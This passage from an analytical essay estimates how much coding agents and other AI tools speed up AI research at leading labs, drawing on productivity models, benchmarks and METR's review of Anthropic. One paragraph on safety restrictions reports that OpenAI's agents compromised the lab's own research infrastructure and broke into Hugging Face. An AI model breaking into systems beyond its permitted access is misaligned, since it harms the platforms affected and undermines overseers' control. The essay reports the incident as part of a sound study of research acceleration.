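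The main reason to expect a long lag is that the technology keeps changing. The team in the earlier example needed five and a half months of use to make up for the experiments it lost while preparing. If a new model makes those preparations obsolete after three months, the team will have gained 12 experiments and lost 21.6, so it would have done better not to reorganise. If agents halve the preparation time, the team loses only 10.8 experiments and gains slightly more than it loses, even after three months.

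A lab that expects a much better model soon may therefore decide to wait, and could then keep waiting for the next one. But while instructions that work around one model's bad habits may be useless a few months later, a good test suite helps with any model. Data from He and colleagues also give some reason to doubt that each new model forces people to start again. Developers' gains grew with their accumulated use of AI and did not clearly jump after any of three major model releases, so much of what they had learned probably carried over.

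The evidence suggests that habits one person or team can change take months to change, while rules that involve the whole lab may take a year or two. The company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to reach its target, with unlimited access to the tools and a public commitment from its management. Reorganisation seems very unlikely to take decades, because a lab doesn't have to wait for its buildings to wear out.

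### Slow adjustment or a fixed bottleneck?

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* argues that AI-assisted software development is now at the bottom of its J-curve, because specifications and checks lag behind the tools. That may be right, but people can say the same of any technology that disappoints. The claim is useful only if it predicts something we wouldn't expect if the bottleneck were permanent.

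The researcher in the running example now codes eight times faster. With a fixed bottleneck, her uplift is 1.78 from the start and stays there. If she first spends two hours a day on tests and documentation, she has six hours left for the work that used to fill her eight-hour day. That work now takes four and a half hours, so her uplift starts at 1.33. It rises to 1.78 when the preparations are finished. If they also save her an hour a day of meetings and explanations, which Amdahl's law treats as fixed, her uplift reaches 2.29.

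Her output never falls below its old level, because the tool speeds up her coding so much. If coding had become only 1.2 times faster, the same two hours of preparation would have left her 18% less productive. Early, weaker tools should therefore cause drops in output more often, which is one possible explanation for why AI made experienced developers 19% slower in METR's early 2025 trial.

| What to measure | Slow adjustment | Fixed bottleneck |
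|---|---|---|
| Finished work, if the AI model stays the same | Keeps rising for months | Rises quickly, then levels off |
| Time spent on tests, documentation and training | High at first, then falls | No particular pattern |
| New teams compared with old ones doing similar work | New teams gain more | Both gain about the same |
| Review queue, with the same number of reviewers | Grows, then shrinks | Stays long |

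The strongest evidence for a bottleneck comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of saved changes by 40%, 140% and 180% respectively. Gains in finished releases were much smaller. The number of new apps in four large app marketplaces rose moderately, but total app use didn't rise.

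Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. If that also held between coding and the rest of the researcher's work, her uplift would be about 1.95, and it could not exceed about 2.5 however fast her coding became. But an elasticity measured soon after people adopt a tool reflects how they work before they have reorganised. If the estimate is low because people are still adjusting, developers who have used the same tools for longer should turn more of their code into releases, and the estimated elasticity should rise with experience.

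At AI labs, new models arrive so often that rising output could come from better organisation or from better AI. A lab could separate the two effects by giving two groups of similar teams the same model for six months and letting one group spend the first month reorganising. Holding back a better model for that long would slow the teams' research. A much less disruptive option would be to record which model each project used, how long the team had worked with agents, and whether the result was ever used in a training run.

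## How much did earlier software tools speed up machine learning research?

Long before coding agents, other software had taken over much of the programming in machine learning research. If those tools saved a lot of work but algorithmic progress did not speed up, agents might not speed it up either. Judging that argument requires knowing how much work the tools saved and whether the pace of progress changed.

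### What each tool made cheaper

To train a neural network, a program has to calculate how the network's error would change with each of its *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers used to derive the formulas for these *gradients* by hand, program them, and repeat both steps whenever they changed the network. Theano, a framework that a Montreal group began developing in 2008, derived the formulas automatically. Researchers could also move a calculation to a GPU by changing one setting (Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues, *Theano*, 2016).

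But Theano turned each program into a fixed graph of operations before running it, which made some loops awkward to write. PyTorch, released in early 2017, avoided this by building the graph while the program runs.

Nobody seems to have measured how many hours researchers saved by having software produce gradients and GPU code. *Theano* (Bastien, Lamblin and colleagues, 2012) compares how fast the finished programs run, not how long people took to write them. If this work had taken a quarter of a researcher's week and then took no time, Amdahl's law would give an overall speedup of 1.33.

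After software automated the calculation of gradients, researchers still needed fast GPU code for the basic operations of a network. Each framework had its own code, which programmers had to retune for every new generation of chips. In 2014 the chip company NVIDIA released cuDNN, a library of ready-made routines. Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014) report in *cuDNN* that the library made Caffe, a popular framework for image recognition, 36% faster on a standard model. Compared with another set of hand-tuned routines, cuDNN ran between 0.8 and 2.25 times as fast, so some researchers gained nothing.

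A 36% gain in training speed shortens a ten-day training run to 7.4 days. This is like having 36% more experiment compute, which makes algorithmic progress about 15% faster in Greenblatt's formula. GPU memory still limited how large a network researchers could train.

Reusing trained models can save far more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned to imitate Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% as much computing power to train. However, someone had to train BERT first, and imitation doesn't by itself produce a model better than the original, so it helps developers catch up with existing models more than it helps them build better ones.

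Shared datasets should make methods easier to compare, but only if everyone tests in the same way. An article on the website of SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, reports that researchers compared 81 algorithms for *pruning*, which removes unneeded connections from a network, and found no clear evidence of improvement over ten years. Every algorithm's inventors had claimed some kind of superiority. Better frameworks had made new pruning methods easier to program, but nobody could tell which ones worked.

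Cloud computing let researchers rent machines instead of buying them. *FireCaffe* (2015) reports near-linear acceleration of training on clusters, so ten times as many machines finish a run in little more than a tenth of the time. The budget for chips then becomes the limit. Experiment trackers, which record the settings and results of every run, save researchers from repeating work they have forgotten, but researchers still have to decide what to run next.

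Guo, in *How Did People Write Machine Learning Code in the Past?*, credits frameworks and cloud computing with greatly lowering the barrier to writing machine learning code. Some of their effect may therefore have come from bringing more people into the field rather than making each person faster.

A tool can also improve algorithms directly. METR (2026) analysed the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. One record came from switching to a new PyTorch feature, which made training 30% faster. The feature was sophisticated, but the contestant mostly just had to adopt it.

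### How fast have algorithms improved?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a model needs to reach the same performance. The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula that, in simplified form, is

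$$L = \frac{A}{(N\,e^{g_N t})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D\,e^{g_D t})^{\beta}}$$

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and t is the year. The exponents α and β measure how much larger models and more text reduce the error. The growth rates g_N and g_D measure how much more researchers get out of the same parameters and text each year. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate g_N + g_D.

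Ho and colleagues' preferred estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a nearly threefold improvement each year, close to the rate Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found for image recognition.

Later estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models. They used families of models with the same training recipe to estimate how much extra compute raises the score, and attributed the remaining improvement to algorithms. Their central estimate of algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, but it falls to fourfold using only the Llama 2 family and rises to twentyfold using only Llama 3.1. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the model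 that reached each level of capability with the least training compute.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold, with a range of 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, December 2025 | Catching up, including post-training, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Best guess for all training | 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 |

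The rise from 3 to 10 doesn't show that progress accelerated, because the estimates cover different years and different kinds of training. Even matching estimates can mislead if they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three sources that give halving times of six to eight months, but two are for the cost of training models and one is for the cost of running them.

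The 2024 estimate could also be far too high. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that labs decide how much data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If labs with unusually good algorithms use less data, data will look less useful than it is, and the formula will attribute too much of the improvement to algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated an exponent of about 0.04 for data, while experiments with fixed algorithms give about 0.37. Taken at face value, the experimental exponent would make the rate of progress nine times slower, with a halving about every six years. Whitfill calls this a first pass, and the bias could also run the other way. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference in exponents to the scale of the models in their data.

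### Would a useful tool change the slope?

Ho and colleagues tested whether the pace of progress changed at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was somewhat faster after every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. PyTorch and the Transformer both came out that year, so the test can't separate their effects. They estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. The test also starts too late to measure the effect of Theano or cuDNN.

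The data are too noisy to show the effect of most tools. With Greenblatt's exponent, the hypothetical uplift of 1.33 from automatic gradients would shorten the halving time from 8.4 months to 7.2. If everyone had the 1.78 uplift of the researcher in the running example, the halving time would be 6.1 months. Both figures are well inside the original interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, and Epoch AI reports a much wider interval with updated data. So even a tool as useful as the researcher's coding agent could have arrived in the middle of the period without a clear change in the data.

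The 2025 study did find that overall capability scores rose 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. Ho and colleagues don't attribute this to a software tool. They suggest that the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, explains much of the faster progress after September 2024. In simulated histories with no acceleration, their method falsely detected one 38% of the time.

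Gradual improvement is even harder to detect. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that if analysts keep updating the baseline, continuous acceleration may never appear as a break in the trend, however large it becomes. It therefore recommends a baseline from a fixed period.

### What a steady pace can hide

Other things changed along with the tools. According to figures that Ho and colleagues cite, the compute used for training doubled about every six months, and companies hired many more researchers. New algorithms and larger models often arrived together. Much of the measured progress may also come from better data, as *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues, and automatic gradients don't help collect data.

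Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) find that many measures of AI progress grew at roughly constant rates over long periods. It might seem that tools contributed little, but ideas may also have become harder to find. A simplified version of Charles Jones's growth model, which leaves out duplicated work, includes both effects:

$$g = \frac{aR}{S^{\theta}}$$

Here g is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency S. R is the amount of research, which includes people and experiment compute, and a is how productive tools make that research. The exponent θ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. For g to stay constant, aR has to grow as fast as S^θ. If R grows at a rate n and a grows at a rate m, g settles at (n + m)/θ.

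Suppose the amount of research grows by 20% a year. The table compares a tool that doubles productivity once with tools that raise it by 20% every year.

| Years after the tool arrives | Pace after a one-off doubling | Pace with 20% gains every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 times the old pace | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

After a one-off doubling, researchers reach the harder problems sooner, and the pace gradually returns to normal. They keep the lead they gained, but ten years later the effect would barely show in the growth rate. If people adopted the tool over several years, the early peak would also be lower.

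The historical trend may already include productivity gains from successive software tools, from Theano to cuDNN to PyTorch, so tools could have mattered a great deal even if the trend is steady. If they had added 8% a year to productivity throughout, the trend would look steady, but without them it would eventually have been 30% slower.

### Are coding agents just another tool?

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a workshop about automating AI research, notes that some observers see AI tools as a mundane development, comparable to programming languages replacing machine code. On that view, AI agents would not change the existing trend in AI progress, just as earlier tools did not.

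A comment on the forum post *Examples of AI increasing AI progress* makes a related argument about AI that helps to improve AI. People who expect this to cause explosive growth think growth so far could have been either explosive or steady, while people who expect it to be an ordinary technology predict only steady growth. Steady growth should therefore count as evidence for the second group's view.

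The lack of a visible acceleration so far is evidence against an explosion, but how strong it is depends on when proponents expected the explosion to happen. Suppose someone initially gives each view a 50% probability, and the non-explosive view predicts no visible acceleration by now. If the explosive view implied a 50% chance of one by now, seeing none lowers that view's probability to 33%. If it implied only a 10% chance, because the tools so far were weak, its probability falls only to 47%.

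A more basic weakness in the argument from earlier tools is its premise that large productivity gains left the pace of progress unchanged. Nobody has measured how much time the tools saved researchers, and estimates of the pace are too rough to rule out a change. Even if the pace was constant, the growth model predicts that it will stay constant only if agents raise productivity about as fast each year as earlier tools did.

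Planned Obsolescence's *AIs accelerating AI research* argues that AI could provide bigger and broader gains than calculators, search engines and better programming languages did, and that these gains could keep increasing as models grow. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives some evidence for this. In 2022, the best models could complete, with 50% reliability, tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. By early 2026, they could complete tasks that take a person about 12 hours, with the same reliability. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* adds that similar advances are now happening across many parts of machine learning at once, and that automation speeds up further automation.

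The fact that agents take over whole tasks is a weaker argument for expecting them to differ from earlier tools, because automatic differentiation also took over a whole task almost perfectly. Researchers then spent their time on the rest of their work, and on larger and more unusual networks whose gradients would have been tedious to derive by hand. Toner and colleagues call this the *expanding pie* model, in which further progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work as AI automates some activities.

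A more important difference is that agents keep improving, but the effect depends on what they get better at. If they only get better at coding, each new model will add less than the last, unless extra code can replace much of the other work. If they learn to choose experiments, they will speed up work that earlier tools such as Theano left to people, and the historical trend will be a poor guide to their effect.

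## Can AI also speed up the steps that hold research back?

If AI speeds up only coding, a researcher's overall speedup soon gets close to the ceiling set by Amdahl's law. But that ceiling applies only if the rest of her work takes as long as it did before AI, and labs now use AI for much of that work too.

Suppose coding goes eight times faster for the researcher who used to spend half her day on it, and the other half of her work goes r times faster. Her uplift is then

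$$U = \frac{1}{\frac{1/2}{8} + \frac{1/2}{r}}$$

With r = 1.5, this is 1/(0.0625 + 0.333), or 2.53 instead of 1.78.

| How many times faster everything except coding goes | Uplift if coding goes 8 times faster | Ceiling if coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.78 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 1.93 | 2.2 |
| 1.25 | 2.16 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.53 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.36 | 6 |

Making the slow half 1.25 times faster helps her more than making coding instantaneous. AI can speed up that half without helping with every task in it. Suppose her other four hours consist of an hour each of planning experiments, fixing broken runs, analysing results and meetings. If AI cuts the planning to 50 minutes, the fixing to 20 and the analysis to 30, the four hours shrink to two hours and 40 minutes, a speedup of 1.5, even though the meetings still take an hour.

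### Reviewing code

Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. Claude now also checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before the change can merge. To test this, Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website. It found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused those incidents before they reached users.

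Good engineers had written this code, and the company's existing checks had missed the bugs, so each bug the automated reviewer caught would have been an improvement. The reviewer may well catch a larger share of ordinary bugs, since the test included only bugs those checks had missed.

Anthropic doesn't give a false-alarm rate, though, and that rate greatly affects how much time people spend. Suppose ten out of 1,000 changes contain a serious bug, and the reviewer catches three of them but also flags 5% of the harmless changes. Engineers then have to investigate about 53 changes to find three bugs. If the reviewer flagged only 1% of the harmless changes, they would investigate about 13.

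Adding an automated reviewer also doesn't shorten the queue unless people stop reading some of the changes themselves. In the earlier queueing example, a reviewer who could handle ten changes a day and received 9.5 took two days on average to return each one. If an automated reviewer could approve three in ten changes without her, she would receive 6.65 a day and return each in about 0.3 days on average. Whether that is wise depends on the code, since a bug in a script for a one-off plot does little harm but one in the training code could spoil weeks of work.

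The retrospective test is a weak guide to research code for two reasons. People notice incidents on a website, but a bug in an experiment may just produce a plausible wrong number. And Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so a reviewer built on the same model may overlook the mistakes Claude tends to make.

### Fixing what breaks

At OpenAI, office hours are emptier and the help channel is quieter, which suggests that agents have reduced the load on the people who help others with broken experiments. OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel that has taken over those questions. The team that stopped its office hours now spends the time on other improvements to its systems.

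When agents answer some of a support team's questions, the team should be able to answer the rest faster. Suppose the team can answer ten questions a day and receives nine, and each reply takes a day on average, including the wait. Agents then take over the three easiest questions each day, which took the team half as long to work on as an average question. The remaining six are harder on average, but the team now answers them in about half a day because it has more spare time.

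Fewer questions could also mean that the infrastructure has become more reliable, or that researchers accept agents' fixes that don't work. The best measure would be how long experiments stay broken, which OpenAI hasn't published. Still, the crash that Claude traced in two hours at Anthropic suggests at least some of agents' fixes work.

### Building and running experiments

OpenAI's agents also complete a growing share of longer research tasks without help. According to The Rundown AI, their estimated success rate doubled to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and rose from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks between March and October 2026.

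We can roughly estimate how much this helps by using the earlier model for converting success rates into speedups, with fifteen minutes of explaining and checking per task.

| Time the task takes by hand | Speedup at the March success rate | Speedup at the October success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 6 hours | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The October speedups are close to the 1.5 that would raise the researcher's uplift to 2.53. But they apply only to tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and many of those were probably coding tasks, which the eightfold speedup already covers.

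Anthropic reports a much higher success rate of 76% on its most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's. Anthropic had a Claude model judge whether each session clearly succeeded without corrections. It also sorted tasks by how open-ended they were, while OpenAI sorted them by how long they would take a person.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the agents monitor training runs reliably but often fail on complex inference code.

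Monitoring is a good task to hand over to an AI agent because runs continue while people sleep. If a run crashes at one in the morning and nobody notices until nine, the chips sit idle for eight hours. An agent that restarts the run within minutes saves cluster time as well as the researcher's time. But with a failure rate of about one in five, a lab would still want an alarm to wake somebody when an expensive run has a problem.

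The agents' weakness at inference code could slow AI research more than it seems to. In reinforcement learning, a model has to generate an enormous number of attempts at tasks before it can learn from them, so slow inference code makes training slow too. Labs also use this code to run their coding agents.

### Choosing what to run next

Once agents can build and run experiments easily, choosing the right ones matters more. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models do this on eight tasks, including curating training data and fine-tuning models. The model being tested decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every test, writes all the experiment code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a common NVIDIA chip, over five days.

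For comparison, 24 experts worked with the same coding agent and budgets. They had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the subject first. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept the best attempt.

They then compared how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing and the model needed 10, the model's *compute multiplier* is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, and each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The comparison favors the experts, because it sets the model's typical attempt against the best of about three people's. But the 95% interval for the multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37,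 so the model's true advantage could be small.

The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends are possible if additional computing brings diminishing returns. Suppose the expert's final score is 1, and each doubling of computing time adds 0.1. A model that reaches 1 in half the time has a compute multiplier of 2 and a final score of 1.1. A later model that needs a quarter of the time has a multiplier of 4, which is twice as high, but its final score of 1.2 is only 9% higher.

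For a lab that is short of chips, the compute multiplier is the more useful measure. In Greenblatt's formula, a multiplier of 2.3 is equivalent to having 2.3 times as much experiment compute, which would make algorithmic progress 1.46 times as fast. An uplift of 1.78 from faster coding would make progress 1.37 times as fast on its own, and twice as fast when combined with the compute multiplier.

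Choosing experiments better could also reduce waiting. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a bigger cluster allows more experiments per round, while a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results. TasteVal measures how far a model gets when experiments run one after another. If a line of research took ten successive ten-day runs, a researcher who chose experiments 2.3 times as efficiently would need about 43 days of training instead of 100.

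All of this assumes that the advantage carries over to a lab's own research, which is doubtful. TasteVal's tasks have a clear score and give quick feedback. But a researcher deciding whether to train a frontier model on the hardest mathematical texts last may have to wait weeks for an answer, and a test on a small model may give the wrong one. The lab's researchers may also be better than the recruited experts, and many already ask AI for advice.

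Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The model's median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and its probability that better research taste alone would lead to runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They describe the substitution as naive, and it depends on a trend less than a year old continuing well beyond expert level.

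Anthropic tested smaller decisions, using records of its own researchers' work from January to March 2026. It selected 129 moments when a researcher took a detour while investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a model scored poorly on a test. It gave various Claude models the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which had access to how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

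Researchers had gone wrong at all of these moments, so Claude only had to improve on a mistake. When Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments where the researcher's move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. At those two rates, about 68% of researchers' decisions would have to be detours for Claude to have the better idea half the time.

The test also has a hindsight problem, because the judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, but nobody had tried Claude's. This probably made Claude look better in the first set and worse in the second. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because the models were tested on the same 129 moments. Each percentage has a standard error of about four points, so the improvement is probably real.

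Claude could still be useful for a second opinion. A researcher who is about to spend two days on a task loses little by asking Claude first, as long as she can tell when its suggestion is better than her own plan.

Anthropic's agents also chose every experiment in a study of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The study used a scale from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. A group of agents reached 97% after 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of computing. That result is impressive, even though two people working 40 hours each would have put in only a tenth as many hours. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

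AI does much worse when nobody has defined success in advance. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily reward a model for code that passes its tests, but rewarding a good choice of research direction is harder because it may take months to tell whether the choice was good.

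Researchers often disagree about such choices too. TASTE, a separate benchmark by Anthropic, contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, with experienced researchers' preferences between them. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model that learned from one group of experts could therefore make choices that another group disagrees with.

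Poor research taste may not hold AI back much if most progress doesn't require good taste. Anthropic argues that ideas like the Transformer arrive years apart, and that progress in between mostly comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. That is plausible, but chips are scarce, so somebody still has to decide what to scale up. OpenAI staff still criticise agents' research judgement, but one researcher there had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last, according to The Rundown AI.

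AI could also help by ranking ideas, whether they come from people or from AI. Foster, Weston, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, trained models to predict which of an AI agent's proposed experiments were most promising before any of them ran. Suppose an agent proposes forty experiments, of which four would work, and the cluster has room for ten. Choosing ten at random finds one success on average. A ranking that doubles the success rate finds two, and random choice would need twice as many chips to match that.

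### Getting more from the same chips

AI can also make experiments run faster. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

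If this worked on all of a lab's training, it would be like having 52 times as many chips. But Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a real training speedup, because it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. If the fast version does the same calculations as the slow one, the slow one used at most 2% of the chip's capacity. A frontier lab's engineers have already spent years tuning their training code. If that code used 40% of the chip's capacity, even perfect code could do the same calculations at most 2.5 times as fast.

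Amdahl's law also applies within a training program. If one routine takes up a fifth of the running time and Claude makes it ten times faster, the whole program runs 1.22 times faster. This speedup is far smaller than 52, but still useful. Under Greenblatt's formula, it would make algorithmic progress about 9% faster. It would also shorten a ten-day run to 8.2 days, and the lab could use the same improvement in its final training run.

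Agents also run on chips, which offsets some of the computing power they save. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. Udinmwen puts the figure at up to $23,000 for the heaviest users. An agent that finds a wasteful routine in the training code can easily make up for what it uses, but one that produces analyses nobody reads uses computing power that an experiment could have used.

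### What is hardest to speed up

In autumn 2026, METR investigated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) But Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how METR reached that conclusion. Even if it is correct, bottlenecks could still slow research considerably without stopping it from accelerating.

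Large training runs still take a long time. In the earlier example with ten days of training, coding eight times faster cut a project from 20 days to 15.6. If the five days of design and analysis also go 1.5 times faster, the project takes 14 days. This raises the researcher's uplift from 1.78 to 2.53, but the project's speedup only from 1.28 to 1.43. If better training code also makes the run 1.22 times faster, the project takes 12.2 days, a speedup of 1.65.

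Checking also limits the gain when agents produce work that no person has read. Suppose an agent does an analysis that would take a researcher two hours, and the researcher needs half an hour to check it. Her speedup on that task can't exceed 4, even if the agent is instantaneous and never wrong. If she has to repeat half the analysis before she trusts it, the limit is 2. She could save time by checking only one analysis in four, but if a fifth of them are wrong, she would miss the errors in 15% of them.

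OpenAI had a similar experience in mathematics, according to The Rundown AI. In October 2026, it published a large collection of results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen more. Mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can check a formal proof, whereas no such check exists for the claim that a training method will work on a larger model.

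Other steps stay slow because labs want people to take them. At OpenAI, people still choose the priorities and which ideas to follow up, and decide when to scale up, pause or release a system. If such decisions took one hour of the researcher's old eight-hour day, her uplift could still reach 8, so that hour isn't a tight limit yet. Waiting for a decision can take longer than making it. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude works out why a pipeline has failed, writes a repair and checks that it works, but an engineer still has to approve the repair before it goes live. If Claude is ready at midnight and the engineer answers at nine, the pipeline stays broken for nine more hours. The lab could let Claude deploy minor fixes itself, but it would then have to decide which fixes count as minor.

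Safety restrictions can add steps to research. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. Agents had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, restored it with substantial restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Researchers had to rebuild their workflows, and most runs on OpenAI's new Astra models over the following weeks tested safety and security improvements.

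Two weeks is less than 4% of a year, but permanent restrictions can take up more time. If they made every project 10% longer, a lab would lose almost five weeks of progress a year. AI may be able to do some of the additional monitoring and testing, and OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will also work on safety. But OpenAI warns that more capable systems can be harder to monitor, so the models that speed up the rest of the work may need slower and more careful checks.

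## Has faster coding led to faster algorithmic progress at the leading labs?

Greenblatt's formula converts an estimate of how much AI helps researchers into an estimate of how much faster progress is. A more direct approach is to check whether a lab's models now improve faster than they used to. For most of 2026, published estimates of both kinds were below a twofold speedup in progress.

In April, Anthropic put its acceleration well short of a doubling. Greenblatt was more sceptical and, according to Mowshowitz, expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt also guessed an uplift of about 1.55 for Redwood Research, which corresponds to an overall progress multiplier of about 1.2.

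In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at revenue instead. Frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined rate rose partly because Anthropic made up a growing share of the total. A similar effect makes trends in AI capabilities hard to interpret.

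In May, METR (2026) criticised the evidence behind Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion, but mostly because of other evidence. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse answer options and counted one missing answer as a negative response. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially long before fully automating it.

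By August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to *saturate*, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for further improvement to show. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

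### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR could make that comparison because Anthropic gave it unusual access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free AI use. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

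METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Simply averaging test scores would be misleading, because developers keep replacing easy tests with harder ones. The index instead gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and looks for the values that best fit

$$\text{share of tasks solved} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

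Here a measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty solves half of its tasks. Many models are tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, so the index can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. The pace of progress is the number of points C rises in a year.

METR included unreleased Anthropic models and dated them by when most employees could first use them. In its main analysis, the models' scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

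The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

A made-up example shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose the best model solves 50% of a set of tasks in the first year, 75% in the second and 95% in the third. If the tasks' difficulties are spread evenly, progress slowed to 0.8 times its old pace, because the score rose by 25 percentage points and then by only 20. If most tasks are of medium difficulty and very hard ones are rare, as the formula above assumes, the model had to improve much more to solve the last few, so progress sped up by a factor of about 1.7.

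When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the difference might arise because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

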